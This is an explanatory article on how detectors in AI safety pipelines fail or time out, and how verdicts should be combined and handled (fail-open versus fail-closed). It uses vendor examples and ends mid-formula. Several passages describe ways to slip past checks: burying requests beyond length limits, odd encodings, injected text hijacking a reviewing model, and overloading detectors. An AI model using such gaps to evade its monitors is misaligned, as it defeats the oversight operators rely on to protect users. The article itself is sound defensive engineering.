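# Graceful degradation in AI safety pipelines: what should happen when a detector fails or is too slow

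## What a safety pipeline is and how its detectors fail

Operators of public AI services usually place checks between users and the language model. For instance, one check might look for requests about committing crimes, and another for somebody's home address in the answer. Each check is a *detector*. It can be a pattern matcher, a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) or a second language model that reviews what the first one wrote. A *safety pipeline* consists of all the detectors that a request, an answer or an action passes through, plus the rule that turns their results into a decision. Vendors mostly sell detectors as "guardrails".

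A working detector returns a *verdict* of safe or unsafe. But detectors are software, often running on another company's servers, and sometimes one crashes, takes too long, returns unusable output or never runs. The pipeline then has a *missing verdict* while the user is still waiting. Engineers call deciding in advance what happens next "graceful degradation", though they don't all use the term the same way.

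### Where the detectors run

LiteLLM's *OpenAI Moderation* documentation describes a gateway that connects applications to models. An operator can set the gateway to check the user's input before the model call or the model's response after it. The input check can also run in parallel with the call, in which case the gateway holds the response until the check finishes. This saves time, but the operator sometimes pays for a response that the gateway then blocks.

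Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters web traffic for other sites, runs a similar gateway. *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway* (Liao, February 2025) gives an example in which a user asks an OpenAI model how to steal company data unnoticed. Llama Guard, Meta's moderation model, classified the prompt as "Non-Violent Crimes", and the gateway returned an error message without contacting OpenAI. Operators can also set the gateway to flag such prompts but still send them to the model.

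Checks on the answer exist because a harmless-looking prompt can still produce a bad answer. The team behind GOV.UK Chat, a British government chatbot, added an output check in 2024 after testers trying to make the system misbehave found problems that the team did not think better instructions to the model could fix. According to its design record, *Output guardrails* (2024), the team chose a single language-model call covering all the checks over a separate call for each because it was faster and cheaper. As a result, one failed call now removes all of those checks, a consequence the record does not discuss.

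When a model can also take actions, such as sending an email or changing a database, a detector can examine a proposed action before it takes effect. Penserai's *LLM guardrails*, which documents a gateway that dispatches actions, gives examples, including a check for personal data in anything bound for an outside provider.

Take a public chat assistant that handles one million requests a day, or about 694 a minute if traffic is steady. It has four detectors:

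- A prompt classifier sorts each request before it reaches the main model.
- An output classifier goes over the draft answer.
- A personal-data detector searches the same draft for things like card numbers and addresses.
- A reviewing language model compares the request and the draft with the operator's written policy. It is there for the cases that classifiers tend to get wrong, such as an answer that is harmless by itself and harmful as a reply to that particular question. It takes seconds, where the other three take a fraction of one.

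On a normal day the assistant sends an answer only if all four verdicts are "safe".

### Thresholds and ordinary mistakes

Many detectors produce a score, and the operator picks a *threshold*, the score at which the pipeline starts to treat content as unsafe. For prompt injection (text meant to override an assistant's instructions), Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps fields* lists a score from 1 to 99, with lower numbers meaning higher risk. Customers can also define their own topics and write rules based on the resulting scores. Cloudflare's *Unsafe and custom topic detection* describes a rule that fires on scores below 20 as strict and one that fires on scores below 50 as permissive. The permissive rule catches more prompts, including more that have little to do with the topic.

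A detector produces a *false positive* when it marks safe content as unsafe, and a *false negative* when it passes unsafe content. In Cloudflare's guide, an example of a false positive is a detector with the topic "financial advice" that also flags a remark that the finance team has finished its quarterly report. If the customer words the topic "seeking financial advice", the remark passes. The guide's example of false negatives is a customer who enters four car makers as one topic. The detector then matches only prompts about the first and misses prompts about the other three.

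The *false-positive rate* is the share of safe items that a detector flags, and the *false-negative rate* is the share of unsafe items that it misses. Suppose that 1% of the assistant's million daily requests are unsafe, and that the prompt classifier has a false-positive rate of 0.5% and a false-negative rate of 10%. Each day it misses 1,000 of the 10,000 unsafe requests and wrongly stops 4,950 of the 990,000 safe ones. If a more cautious threshold halves the misses to 500 but raises the false-positive rate to 2%, the classifier wrongly stops 19,800 safe requests a day. These numbers are invented, but every operator faces some version of this tradeoff. The GOV.UK team singled out the false-positive rate to monitor once its pilot went live, because wrongly blocked answers would make the service less useful. It accepted some misses because the pilot was closed to the public.

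All of this happens with every detector in working order.

### How a verdict goes missing

The table lists the main ways the chat assistant can end up without a usable verdict. JSON, in the third row, is a standard text format that programs use to exchange data.

| Kind of failure | Example in the chat assistant | What the pipeline receives |
|---|---|---|
| No connection | A network fault cuts off the region that hosts the output classifier | A connection error |
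| Timeout | The reviewing language model is still working through a long draft when the time limit passes | Nothing, by the time it matters |
| Malformed output | The reviewing model writes a paragraph of commentary where the pipeline expects a JSON field with "safe" or "unsafe" | Text that it cannot parse |
| Input too long or of an unsupported type | A user pastes in a 200-page contract, or uploads a photograph to a text-only classifier | A "skipped" status at best, an ordinary-looking "nothing found" at worst |
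| Check never run on a route | Developers add a voice mode and forget to connect the personal-data detector to it | Nothing, and it expects nothing |
| Meaningless scores | A bad configuration file makes the prompt classifier give every request the same score | A well-formed score |

The failures in the first three rows usually produce an error that the pipeline can catch. Such outages are routine. In May 2026 a network fault hit the programming interface of Cisco's AI Defense, a commercial screening service, in one European region. According to the timeline in Cisco's *Network Connectivity Issue in eu-central-1* (2026), the fix took a little under three hours. Slowness can do the same damage as a broken connection. Pingoru's *DLP API Currently Unavailable* (2026), a copy of a Cloudflare status notice, records ten minutes in April 2026 when delays in a data-loss-prevention service, which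 looks for confidential material leaving an organisation, made some of its functions unavailable.

Code that catches a detector's error can still handle it badly. tianpan.co's *Your guardrail is a model too* (2026), a practitioner's essay, describes forty minutes in which every user request failed although the main model was healthy. The safety classifier had timed out, a layer of software had wrapped the timeout in a generic error, and the code that handled generic errors returned a refusal. In the example service, about 27,800 people would have received refusals even though no detector had flagged their requests. The essay offers no data, so it is better read as an illustration than as a measured incident. Still, it plausibly argues that teams treat a detector like a settings file and leave it off the dashboards that would show it failing.

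### Failures that the pipeline does not notice

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis et al., 2004) distinguishes signalled service failures, which come with a warning, from unsignalled ones. The failures in the last three rows of the table can all be unsignalled.

A detector can report when an input is too long for it to check fully. Model Armor, Google's service for screening prompts and responses, has a limit of 10,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) for its prompt-injection filter and 130,000 for its sensitive-data filter. According to Google Cloud's documentation, a filter given a longer input still reports a match if it finds something, but if it finds nothing, it reports that it skipped execution rather than that it found no match. This is the right design because a match is informative even if the filter covered only part of the text,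 but finding nothing in that part doesn't show that the whole text is clean. Without a separate status for skipped checks, an overlong prompt would appear clean whenever the detector found nothing.

Failures are harder to notice when content takes a route that the detector doesn't cover, because no component reports an error. Microsoft's Copilot Chat had a policy that should have kept confidential email out of its answers. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports that a code fault let the assistant use labelled messages from the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Customers first reported the problem on 21 January 2026, and Microsoft's advisory is dated 3 February. The advisory describes the cause only as a "code issue", so the check may have been absent on those folders or may have run without effect, and users would have seen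 the same result in either case.

In Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025, one fault made a bot detector fail visibly on some systems and silently on others. A change to database permissions doubled the size of a file that the detector loads every few minutes, pushing it over a built-in limit. On Cloudflare's newer proxy software, requests ended in visible server errors. The older software showed no errors but gave every request a bot score of zero. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Cloudflare, 2025) notes that customers with rules against bots would have seen many false positives. These were false positives only because a low score means "bot". If a low score had meant "human", the same zero would have let every bot through, and fewer people would have complained.

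A short unnoticed gap in detection can add few misses to those a detector makes anyway. Pingoru's *AI Gateway Prompts not scanned for DLP* (2026) lists a 21-minute incident in May 2026 in which Cloudflare did not correctly scan certain prompts. If the prompt classifier in the example service failed for 21 minutes and the pipeline kept running without it, about 14,600 requests would go unchecked. Roughly 146 of them would be unsafe, including 131 that the classifier would normally have caught, compared with the usual 1,000 misses a day. But this estimate assumes that unsafe requests arrive at the same rate during the gap as before it. That assumption is weak for oversized inputs, since anyone who knows the limit can exceed it on purpose.

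Outsiders may learn little about a detector's failure. On 27 October 2026 at 16:31 UTC, Cloudflare opened a status entry, *Issues with AI Security for Apps* (2026), about "intermittent failures in unsafe topic detection". Three minutes later it marked the issue as identified. Neither update includes the cause, the share of requests affected, or whether those requests went through. Because the failures were intermittent, a customer who sent a test prompt may well have received a correct verdict while other prompts got none.

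The field that customers' rules check makes this worse. According to Cloudflare's *cf.llm.prompt.unsafe_topic_detected*, the field is true when the list of unsafe categories is not empty. A clean prompt produces an empty list, but the list is presumably also empty when the detector returns nothing, so a rule that checks only this field could not distinguish the two cases.

### Failing to run and getting it wrong

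"Failures in detection" could mean that the detector did not run, or that it ran and missed things. These problems need different fixes. If a classifier labels a cleverly disguised request as safe, an operator can use a better classifier or change the threshold. Better accuracy would not help if the classifier crashed before returning a verdict. Some software explicitly distinguishes a failure to run from a verdict. Mend's *Error handling*, the documentation for a library of checks, describes one field for "the check failed to execute" and another for "the check found a violation".

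Graceful degradation deals with detectors that give no verdict. It covers wrong verdicts only when they are effectively missing, as with the bot scores of zero. A workable test is whether the output still depends on the input. A classifier with a 10% false-negative rate still provides information, but one that returns zero for everything provides none, so the pipeline should handle it as if it were switched off. A constant zero is easy to spot on a documented scale of 1 to 99 because it is not a valid score, but a classifier stuck at 50 would take longer to find.

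### What graceful degradation means here

In ordinary reliability engineering, graceful degradation aims to keep a system available. Google Cloud's *Design for graceful degradation* describes a system that keeps working under high load, possibly with reduced performance or accuracy. AWS's *REL05-BP01 Implement graceful degradation to transform applicable hard dependencies into soft dependencies* extends the idea to failed components. For example, an online shop that cannot load its personal recommendations should still show the rest of the page.

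Detectors fit this pattern badly. Losing the recommendations leaves the customer with a thinner page, but a user can't tell when the output classifier is missing, because they see what they would have seen anyway. TrueFoundry, which sells an AI gateway, applies the availability definition quite literally. It offers a setting that lets content through when a guardrail has an error, and calls this "graceful degradation". The company reasonably argues that an outage at a guardrail provider should not take the whole application down, and it recommends a stricter setting where compliance requires it. But letting content through during an error removes the safety check entirely.

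When a system cannot meet all its requirements, which one should give way depends on the service, according to AWS's guidance. For payments, consistency may matter more than availability, and some services need complete audit records even when the monitoring system is down. A safety verdict can be just as essential. For a safety pipeline, graceful degradation therefore means that the service may get worse when a detector fails, but the safety decision stays clear. The assistant may become slower, cover fewer subjects or stop answering for a while. Each request still ends in an outcome that the operator chose beforehand and that the logs record, and a missing verdict never counts as "safe".

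Graceful degradation allows for more than the two settings that most products offer, *fail-open* (let the content through when a verdict is missing) and *fail-closed* (withhold it). Avizienis and his co-authors counted everything from minor reductions to emergency service and safe shutdown as degraded modes, and they had the system signal the reduced mode to its users. If the reviewing language model is down, the chat assistant could keep answering questions about opening hours but stop answering questions about medication, provided that it tells users so.

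## Missing verdicts and how to combine them

A pipeline needs a third verdict, "missing", in addition to "safe" and "unsafe". Every required detector starts with this verdict, and only a valid result can replace it. Code often has no place for a third value because it stores the verdict in a Boolean, which holds only true or false. If a developer writes "flagged = false" at the top of a function, meaning to change it if the detector finds something, the code records a safe verdict before the detector has started.

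Suppose the chat assistant's prompt classifier times out. If the surrounding code catches the error, logs it and carries on, the function returns its initial value, false. Programmers call this swallowing an exception. The output classifier might instead return a list of the harms it found. If the calling code starts with an empty list, a crash and a harmless answer both leave it empty. Cloudflare's unsafe-topic field probably has this ambiguity. Checking all the verdicts together doesn't necessarily help. In Python, checking whether every item in an empty list is "safe" gives true, because the list contains no counterexample. So if all four detectors crashed and the code collected only the results that arrived, the pipeline would treat every verdict as safe.

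### Azure's unfiltered completions

Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, offers OpenAI's models with a content filter that checks both the prompt and the model's answer (the "completion") for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. An application learns what happened mainly from the HTTP status, a web server's numeric code for how a request went (200 means success), and a field called `finish_reason`, which records why the text ended. The table is based on Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* as of April 2026 and covers calls that return the whole answer at once.

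| What happened | HTTP status | `finish_reason` | Text returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter blocked the prompt | 400 | None | None |
| The filter blocked the completion | 200 | `content_filter` | Usually none |
| The filter passed everything | 200 | `stop` or `length` | The full completion |
| The filter was down or too slow | 200 | `length`, in Microsoft's example | The full completion, unfiltered |

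The only sign of trouble in the last row is an error inside another field, `content_filter_results`. The error has the code `content_filter_error` and the message "The contents are not filtered".

An application that never reads that field can't distinguish the last two rows of the table, because everything it checks is the same in both. It sends a user's question and gets back a status of 200, so its error handling doesn't run. The `finish_reason` is `length`, so the code that would replace blocked text with an apology doesn't run either, and the application shows the user the text. This can happen even if the developer tested both branches carefully and both worked.

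An application that does read the field can still misinterpret it. Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)* includes sample output from a working filter, which has an entry for each category with `filtered` set to false and a severity of "safe". The error object has no such entries. Code that checks whether any category has `filtered` set to true will treat the two alike, because it finds no true value in either. Checking that all four categories have `filtered` set to false is better, because a missing entry fails that check.

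That test works only if the response includes the entries. Microsoft returns them in all scenarios for the interface version dated 1 February 2024 and for preview versions since June 2023. In the older format, a clean response has no moderation details, so the application has to look for the error itself. It also needs the right field name. As of November 2025, a related page in Microsoft's documentation spelled the field `content_filter_result`, without the final "s". One of the two spellings may be a typo, but a developer who copied the wrong one would find no error during an outage and would notice nothing wrong while the filter was working. Testing the application before launch with a made-up response that contains the error would catch this.

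There is a reasonable case for Microsoft's design, because a broken filter doesn't take down thousands of customers' products, and a careful customer gets enough information to withhold the text. Microsoft also lists checking for the error object among its best practices. But a customer who does no extra work will show unfiltered text when the filter fails. *Content filtering overview* gives no failure rate, but if the filter failed to finish in time for one completion in a thousand, a service the size of the chat assistant would send out 1,000 unfiltered answers a day.

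A missing verdict may not come with an error. Microsoft's newer Foundry platform lets an operator bundle several checks into one "guardrail" and apply it to a model or an agent (a model that can take actions). One of these, groundedness detection, checks whether the supplied source documents support an answer. According to Microsoft, as of June 2026 an operator could include this check in a guardrail for an agent, but it would have no effect on the agent. The troubleshooting advice starts from an agent whose behaviour doesn't match its configuration, which suggests that operators don't get a clear warning. A pipeline can catch this kind of gap only by comparing the results it received with a fixed list of the detectors it requires.

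### A bot score of zero

Azure reports a missing verdict in a separate field, but during Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025, a missing verdict appeared as a number in the same field as ordinary verdicts.

The oversized file in that outage listed the features, or traits of a request, that the bot detector uses to judge whether a person or a program sent it. The detector normally used about 60 features and had a limit of 200. According to Cloudflare's post-mortem, the newer proxy software failed when the file exceeded that limit because no code handled the error, while the older software kept running and gave requests a bot score of zero. The first errors appeared at 11:28 UTC, most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and the last affected services recovered at 17:06.

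Cloudflare's *Bot scores* gives a scale from 1 (almost certainly a bot) to 99 (almost certainly a human). A score of zero means "not computed" and does not indicate that the request is safe or human. Cloudflare's *Bot signals* already had the same entry in April 2025, before the outage. But customers write rules that compare the score with a number, and those rules treat zero like any other number.

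The effect depends on details that a customer could easily mistake for matters of style. The conditions below come from the examples in Cloudflare's *Challenge bad bots*. A "challenge" is a test that real visitors should be able to pass.

| Condition in the rule | Action | What happens to a score of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Score below 30, and not a known good bot | Block | Blocked, unless it is a known good bot |
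| Score equal to 1 | Block | Not blocked |
| Score above 1 and below 30 | Challenge | Not challenged |
| Score below 2, for a named mobile app | Block | Blocked, if it comes from that app |

On a scale of 1 to 99, "equal to 1" and "below 2" match the same scores, and they differ only at zero. Cloudflare suggests the second and third rules as a pair, which together cover the same range as "below 30". During the outage, a site with the single "below 30" rule would have turned away its human visitors, while a site with the pair would have let in everyone, including bots.

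Customers certainly had access to the first kind of rule at the time. Cloudflare was already offering it as an example in September 2025, and it is consistent with the false positives that the company reported. The number of customers with rules of the second kind is unknown. The post-mortem doesn't mention any customers letting bots in, but such customers would have had little reason to complain.

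The same outage had the opposite effect on Cloudflare's email security service, which temporarily lost a source of information about the reputation of IP addresses. The loss made spam detection less accurate and prevented some checks on newly registered domains from triggering. Cloudflare observed no critical effect on customers, but a check that doesn't trigger tends to let a message through, whereas a bot score of zero tended to keep people out. In both products, whether the failure let things through or blocked them depended on how someone had set up the scale or the rule, apparently without deciding what should happen when information is missing.

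A customer can't treat every zero as a fault, either, because Cloudflare also gives a zero to its own internal requests and to requests that another feature redirects before the bot detector can run. A pipeline needs to distinguish a detector that failed from one that the request never required, and a zero doesn't show which one happened. The simplest solution is to decide which detectors a request requires before running any of them, and to count a verdict as missing only if its detector is on that list.

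The silent failure was the milder one for services that ignored the bot score. Customers on the old software who had no rules using the score saw no impact. At 13:05, Cloudflare's engineers used a similar difference to reduce the impact on two of the affected products, moving them to an older version of the proxy where the fault was also present but did less damage.

In a May 2026 follow-up, Cloudflare reports that its software now rejects a bot-detection file it can't read and keeps using the previous one. If there is no previous file, the system lets traffic through. Cloudflare doesn't specify what score customers' rules would get in that last case. If the score is still zero, a rule that blocks everything below 30 would go on blocking traffic that Cloudflare meant to let through.

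### What libraries do when a check fails to run

Developers who don't want to write this logic themselves can use a library such as OpenAI's Guardrails, which wraps calls to a model and runs checks around them. According to OpenAI's *Quickstart*, the `raise_guardrail_errors` setting controls what happens when a check can't run, for instance because its configuration names an invalid model. The setting is off by default, so the failed check returns `tripwire_triggered=False`, the same value as a check that finds no problem, and the request continues. If the developer turns the setting on, the library raises an exception instead. The TypeScript version has the same default.

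OpenAI calls the default "Fail-Safe Mode" and the strict alternative "Fail-Secure Mode". But engineers usually call a machine fail-safe if a fault leaves it in a harmless state, like a train whose brakes come on when the air pressure drops. OpenAI's fail-safe mode is what safety engineers would call fail-open, so someone choosing by name could easily pick the opposite of what they wanted.

By contrast, when a check detects a violation, the library raises an exception and blocks the request by default, according to OpenAI's *Tripwires*. An application that never reads its check results will therefore still stop when a check finds a violation, but not when the check crashes.

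The information isn't lost, though. OpenAI's *Types* defines the record that each check returns, and it includes a second true-or-false field, `execution_failed`. Together the two fields can express all three values:

| `tripwire_triggered` | `execution_failed` | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| False | False | Safe |
| True | False | Unsafe |
| False | True | Missing |
| True | True | Contradictory, so best treated as missing |

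Code that reads only the first column can't tell the first row from the third. Reading both columns may not be enough either, because `execution_failed` is false unless something sets it. If a developer's custom check calls an outside service, catches the network error itself, and returns "not triggered", the record has false in both fields. The library can't detect the failure, even with the strict setting on, because no exception reaches it.

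Mend's library has the same setting with the same default, and its documentation gives more examples of what can make a check fail, including a missing dependency and a network error. Unlike the other library, it also returns detected violations as results and raises no exception unless the developer changes the setting, according to Mend's *Enforcement*. This is arguably more consistent, because a developer has to read the results anyway and may notice the failure field while doing so. But an application that never reads the results is protected against neither violations nor crashed checks. Two libraries with very similar interfaces don't establish what is normal in the industry.

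A developer who turns on strict mode also needs to add a second exception handler that records the verdict as missing. The sample code in OpenAI's *Quickstart* catches only the exception for a violation. An exception for a failure to run would presumably go past it to the application's generic error handling, which is how the outage in tianpan.co's essay became a string of refusals.

The sample code adds a user's message to the conversation history only after the checks pass, so that blocked messages don't go back to the model on every later turn. By default, a message whose check crashed counts as having passed, so it enters the history and is sent to the model again each time the user writes something.

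Some products let operators set separate error-handling policies for requests and responses. One is WSO2's gateway, which can call Microsoft's content-safety service. Separate policies are useful because a check on the response may still catch problems caused by an unchecked request, but there may be no later check if the response itself goes unchecked.

### Combining verdicts when one is missing

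After the pipeline records a verdict as missing, it still has to combine it with the others. Whatever the combination rule, the pipeline can apply it twice, first with the missing verdict set to "safe" and then with it set to "unsafe". If the decision is the same both times, the missing verdict couldn't have changed it, and the pipeline can act on that decision. If the decisions differ, the result is undecided.

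In the chat assistant, any detector can block a request. If one verdict is unsafe and another is missing, the request is unsafe regardless of the missing verdict. If one is safe and the other is missing, the result depends on the missing verdict, so the request is undecided. Some operators may prefer a vote, in which two of three detectors have to agree. The next table covers every combination of three verdicts, ignoring order. Its last column shows the result of the vote if the software turns each missing verdict into "safe".

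| Three verdicts | Any detector can block | Two of three decide | Two of three, with missing coded as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safe, safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Safe, safe, unsafe | Unsafe | Safe | Safe |
| Safe, unsafe, unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Unsafe, unsafe, unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Safe, safe, missing | Undecided | Safe | Safe |
| Safe, unsafe, missing | Unsafe | Undecided | Safe |
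| Unsafe, unsafe, missing | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Safe, missing, missing | Undecided | Undecided | Safe |
| Unsafe, missing, missing | Unsafe | Undecided | Safe |
| Missing, missing, missing | Undecided | Undecided | Safe |

The second-to-last row is the worst. The only detector that ran flagged the content, and two detectors that didn't run outvoted it.

A developer might try to avoid this by dropping the missing detectors and taking a majority of the rest. That fixes the second-to-last row but not the one above it, where a single safe verdict now decides the outcome even though the operator asked for two. One safe and one unsafe verdict produce a tie, and if the code blocks content only when unsafe verdicts outnumber safe ones, the content goes out.

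Voting handles missing verdicts better than a rule that lets any single detector block a request. Suppose each of three detectors fails to give a verdict on 0.1% of a million daily requests, the failures are independent, and any two detectors disagree on 5% of requests. About 3,000 requests a day will lack at least one verdict. If any detector can block, nearly all of these will be undecided. If the detectors vote, a request is undecided only when the two remaining detectors disagree, which happens about 150 times a day, or when two or more verdicts are missing, which happens about three times.

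These figures are invented, and the most doubtful assumption is that the detectors fail independently. Detectors that share a network, a provider or a configuration file tend to fail together. In Microsoft's example, one error object replaces the results for all the filter's categories. If all three detectors failed together, both voting and the stricter rule would leave every request undecided.

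Voting also makes sense only if the detectors check for the same thing, and the chat assistant's detectors don't. If the personal-data detector finds a card number in a draft, it doesn't matter that two other detectors found no crime and no breach of policy. To benefit from voting, an operator would have to run and pay for three personal-data detectors.

None of these rules determines whether the service should block an undecided request, which is a separate choice.

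### Averaging scores

Some pipelines average their detectors' scores before applying a threshold. Suppose three detectors each give a score from 0 to 1, where higher means more dangerous, and the pipeline blocks anything with an average of 0.4 or more. Two of them return 0.9 and 0.1, and the third crashes. The average of the two scores is 0.5, so the pipeline would block the content. But if the software records the missing score as zero, it treats the crash as the safest possible rating. The average is then 1.0 divided by 3, or about 0.33, and the pipeline lets the content through.

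Averaging the two available scores to get 0.5 also involves a guess, because it gives the same result as assuming that the third detector would have returned 0.5. That detector could have returned anything from 0 to 1, so the full average could be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.67. The threshold lies inside that range, so the result is undecided. The pipeline would have blocked the content if the third score had been 0.2 or more, and released it otherwise.

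Filling the gap both ways therefore works for averages too. If the scores that did arrive add up to *S*, and *m* of *n* detectors are missing, the lowest possible average is *S*/*n* and the highest is (*S* + *m*)/*n*. The pipeline can block if the lowest is at or above the threshold and release if the highest is below it. With scores of 0.9 and 0.8, the lowest possible average is 0.57, so the content counts as unsafe whatever the third detector would have found. With scores of 0.1 and 0.05, the highest is 0.38, so the content counts as safe. An operator might still want all three verdicts in that case, because an average can hide one very high score.

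A zero has the opposite effect on a scale like Cloudflare's, where low scores mean danger. Suppose a pipeline averages the scores of three detectors and blocks any request that averages below 60. If one detector crashes and the other two return 90 and 80, the two working scores average 85. Counting the crash as a zero lowers the average to about 57, so the pipeline blocks a request that both working detectors scored above 60.

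Developers can mark a missing score with "not a number", a special value in many programming languages. Any average that includes it is also "not a number", so the missing score can't pull the result up or down unnoticed. But every greater-than or less-than comparison with this value is false. The rule "block if the average is above 0.4" would therefore let the content out, while "release if the average is below 0.4" would hold it back. To avoid this, the pipeline has to check for missing scores before it compares the average with the threshold.

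## Why a failed check should not lead to an ordinary answer

When the verdicts that arrived don't settle what to do with a request, the pipeline must either fail open (let the content through) or fail closed (withhold it). Many teams have one of these policies without having discussed it. According to tianpan.co, the choice usually follows from how someone wrote the error handling. Code that logs a detector's error and continues is fail-open, while code that turns every detector error into a refusal is fail-closed.

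The usual argument for failing closed goes back to *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 survey of how shared computers can keep one user's files from other users. One of its eight design principles, "fail-safe defaults", is that a system should refuse access unless it finds a reason to permit it. A bug in such a system tends to lock out somebody who should get in, and people notice quickly. If the system instead permits access unless it finds a reason to refuse, a bug tends to let in somebody who shouldn't get in, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

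Most detectors flag content that should be refused, and one that has crashed flags nothing. The pipeline can still require permission by releasing an answer only after every required detector has returned "safe". Another of the eight principles, complete mediation, requires a check on every access, including during startup, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when a detector is likely to be missing.

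The principle needs some care when an AI service borrows it. People do notice a total outage quickly, but a detector that fails on one request in a thousand can turn people away for weeks, because blocked users rarely report it. They rephrase, try again or leave. Withholding can also cost more here than in the 1975 examples. A locked file will usually still be there tomorrow, while somebody asking about a medicine may need the answer tonight. Saltzer and Schroeder themselves thought that their principles worked best as warnings and not as absolute rules. So the case for an AI service needs its own argument, which has four premises:

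1. The operator added the check because unchecked output carries a risk that the operator would not accept.
2. Without the verdict that risk returns, and it may be higher than before, because unusual inputs are likelier to break a detector.
3. The user cannot tell an unchecked answer from a checked one.
4. The service can give a better response than an ordinary answer at a bearable cost.

If all four premises hold, the service should not send an ordinary answer. This conclusion is weaker than "always refuse", because the service could still send a prewritten message, a narrower answer or an offer to pass the question to a person. Each premise can also be false for a particular detector or group of users.

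### Why the operator added the check

Penserai's gateway blocks actions by default when its language-model check can't run. According to Penserai's documentation, operators who switch the check on have asked for it and would expect the gateway to stop an action that hasn't been checked. The GOV.UK Chat team added its output check for a similar reason, because testers had already provoked bad answers (*govuk-chat*, 2024).

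The argument against giving an ordinary answer after a failed check doesn't apply to detectors that an operator runs only to collect statistics. For example, TrueFoundry's gateway has an "Audit" setting that logs violations but still lets the content through. If a detector in this mode fails, the operator loses only a log entry, because even flagged content would have been released, so the detector doesn't belong on the list of required detectors.

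The strongest objection is that harmful requests are rare and operators already accept some misses. In the earlier example of a 21-minute gap, the chat assistant missed only about 131 more unsafe requests than usual. A critic could argue that preventing those misses doesn't justify turning away 14,600 people.

For some services, it is reasonable to ask whether a failed check should still lead to an ordinary answer. But an operator accepts the detector's ordinary misses because catching them would require a stricter threshold and produce thousands more false positives every day. Preventing misses during an outage means withholding ordinary answers, and how much that matters depends on how long the outage lasts and what people get instead. The operator also has to consider the severity of the harm, multiplying it by the probability. If one unchecked answer in 2,000 gives a teenager instructions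 for self-harm, the other 1,999 don't make up for it.

### The model's own training

Developers train language models to refuse many harmful requests, so a service that loses a detector still has some protection. In the chat assistant, 1% of requests are unsafe. Suppose the main model refuses or safely redirects 19 out of 20 of these. Then only 0.05% of all requests would lead to a harmful draft.

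Training still leaves 500 harmful drafts a day, which is why the operator pays for output checks. Training has already had its effect by the time a draft reaches the output classifier, so treating it as a substitute for the check counts the same protection twice. An operator who thinks training is enough has no reason to pay for the detector.

The risk can also be higher than the daily average when a verdict is missing, because some of the things that break a detector are more common in harmful requests:

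- Somebody who knows a detector's length limit can bury a request in a document that exceeds it.
- Odd encodings and mixed alphabets, which people use to disguise requests, can also crash a parser.
- A reviewing language model may take longer over a borderline draft than over a recipe for soup, so the borderline draft is likelier to hit the time limit.
- Text written to hijack the main model may also hijack the reviewing model, which then returns something that the pipeline can't parse.

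These mechanisms are plausible, but how much they matter will vary between services. A severed network cable affects every request alike, so a missing verdict is no evidence about any particular request. If one request times out while thousands of others pass, there is more reason to suspect it. Operators can measure this after a failure by running the detector on the saved requests that lacked a verdict and comparing the share it flags with the share it flags on a normal day.

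### What the user sees

A chat answer looks the same whether or not a classifier checked it, and when Azure returns a completion unfiltered, even the application can fail to detect this. People who trust the service will trust the unchecked answer too, and may act on it.

Labelling the answer "not checked" is better than giving it without a warning, and a labelled answer is no longer quite an ordinary one. The label might be enough for an experienced programmer who can test the code that the assistant wrote. It helps a worried parent much less, because the parent has no way to check the answer. It doesn't help if the user is the person the check was meant to stop, or if the harm falls on somebody else, such as a stranger whose home address the answer contains.

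### When withholding does harm

The last premise is the easiest to dispute, because withholding an answer can hurt people too. Suppose somebody tells the chat assistant they are thinking about suicide, the output classifier times out, and the screen shows "Something went wrong". That could be worse than almost any answer the model would have written. Or suppose an engineer at a chemical plant has four minutes to stop a runaway reaction and asks the assistant how to do it. The question may look much like one from somebody with bad intentions.

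Instead of an ordinary answer or an error message, the service can send the person in crisis a short text with the number of a crisis line. A clinician will have approved this text months earlier, and it needs no detector. The text is impersonal, and some people will close the window when they see it, but conversations about suicide are where an unchecked answer can do the most damage. If the prompt classifier is the detector that crashed, the pipeline can't detect that this user is in crisis, so the service has to show the crisis number whenever it withholds an answer.

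The objection partly succeeds in the engineer's case, because a prewritten text can't cover every emergency in a plant. If a service expects such users, its operator should give them a separate route with a login, since anyone can type that they are an engineer. The operator may reasonably decide that an unchecked answer is better than none on this route.

People may also get tired of being blocked. Suppose that each of the chat assistant's four detectors fails to return a verdict on 0.1% of requests, independently of the others. About 4,000 requests a day then lack at least one verdict. If the pipeline withheld all of these answers, it would turn away nearly as many people as the prompt classifier's 4,950 daily false positives already do. A product manager who sees the complaints will want to switch the strict setting off. OpenAI has reported that users of agents similarly drop protections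 because of the friction of approvals. Saltzer and Schroeder include "psychological acceptability" in their list because people apply a protection correctly only if it is easy to use.

An operator can reduce the friction of a strict rule without letting content through on errors. It can make the detectors more reliable, make the withheld response more useful, or take a detector off the required list. Reducing friction matters because a strict rule dropped after a month probably protects fewer people than a milder one kept for years. Taking a detector off the list also removes some protection, but it does so openly, and someone has to take responsibility for it. A setting that quietly lets content through on errors leaves everyone believing that the check is still required.

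tianpan.co raises one more objection, that attackers can use blocking as a weapon. The essay cites research in which strings of about 30 characters, hidden in a shared prompt template, made Llama Guard 3 flag more than 97% of the requests that contained them. This is a real problem, but it isn't really an argument against failing closed. The strings produce false verdicts of "unsafe", not missing ones, so a fail-open pipeline would block those requests too. An attacker who could overload the detector would be a better example. Against a fail-closed service, that attacker can cause an outage. Against a fail-open service, the same attacker can send anything through unchecked.

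### A rule for deciding

The objections about rarity and about the harm of withholding both depend on weighing the losses from releasing an answer against those from withholding it. For a request with a missing verdict, let *p* be the chance that the ordinary answer would be harmful. Let *H* be the loss from releasing a harmful answer and *B* the loss from withholding a harmless one. For simplicity, releasing a harmless answer and withholding a harmful one both have zero loss.

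Releasing the answer then costs *pH* on average, and withholding it costs (1 − *p*)*B*. Withholding is cheaper when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*, which rearranges to:

*p* > *B*/(*B* + *H*)

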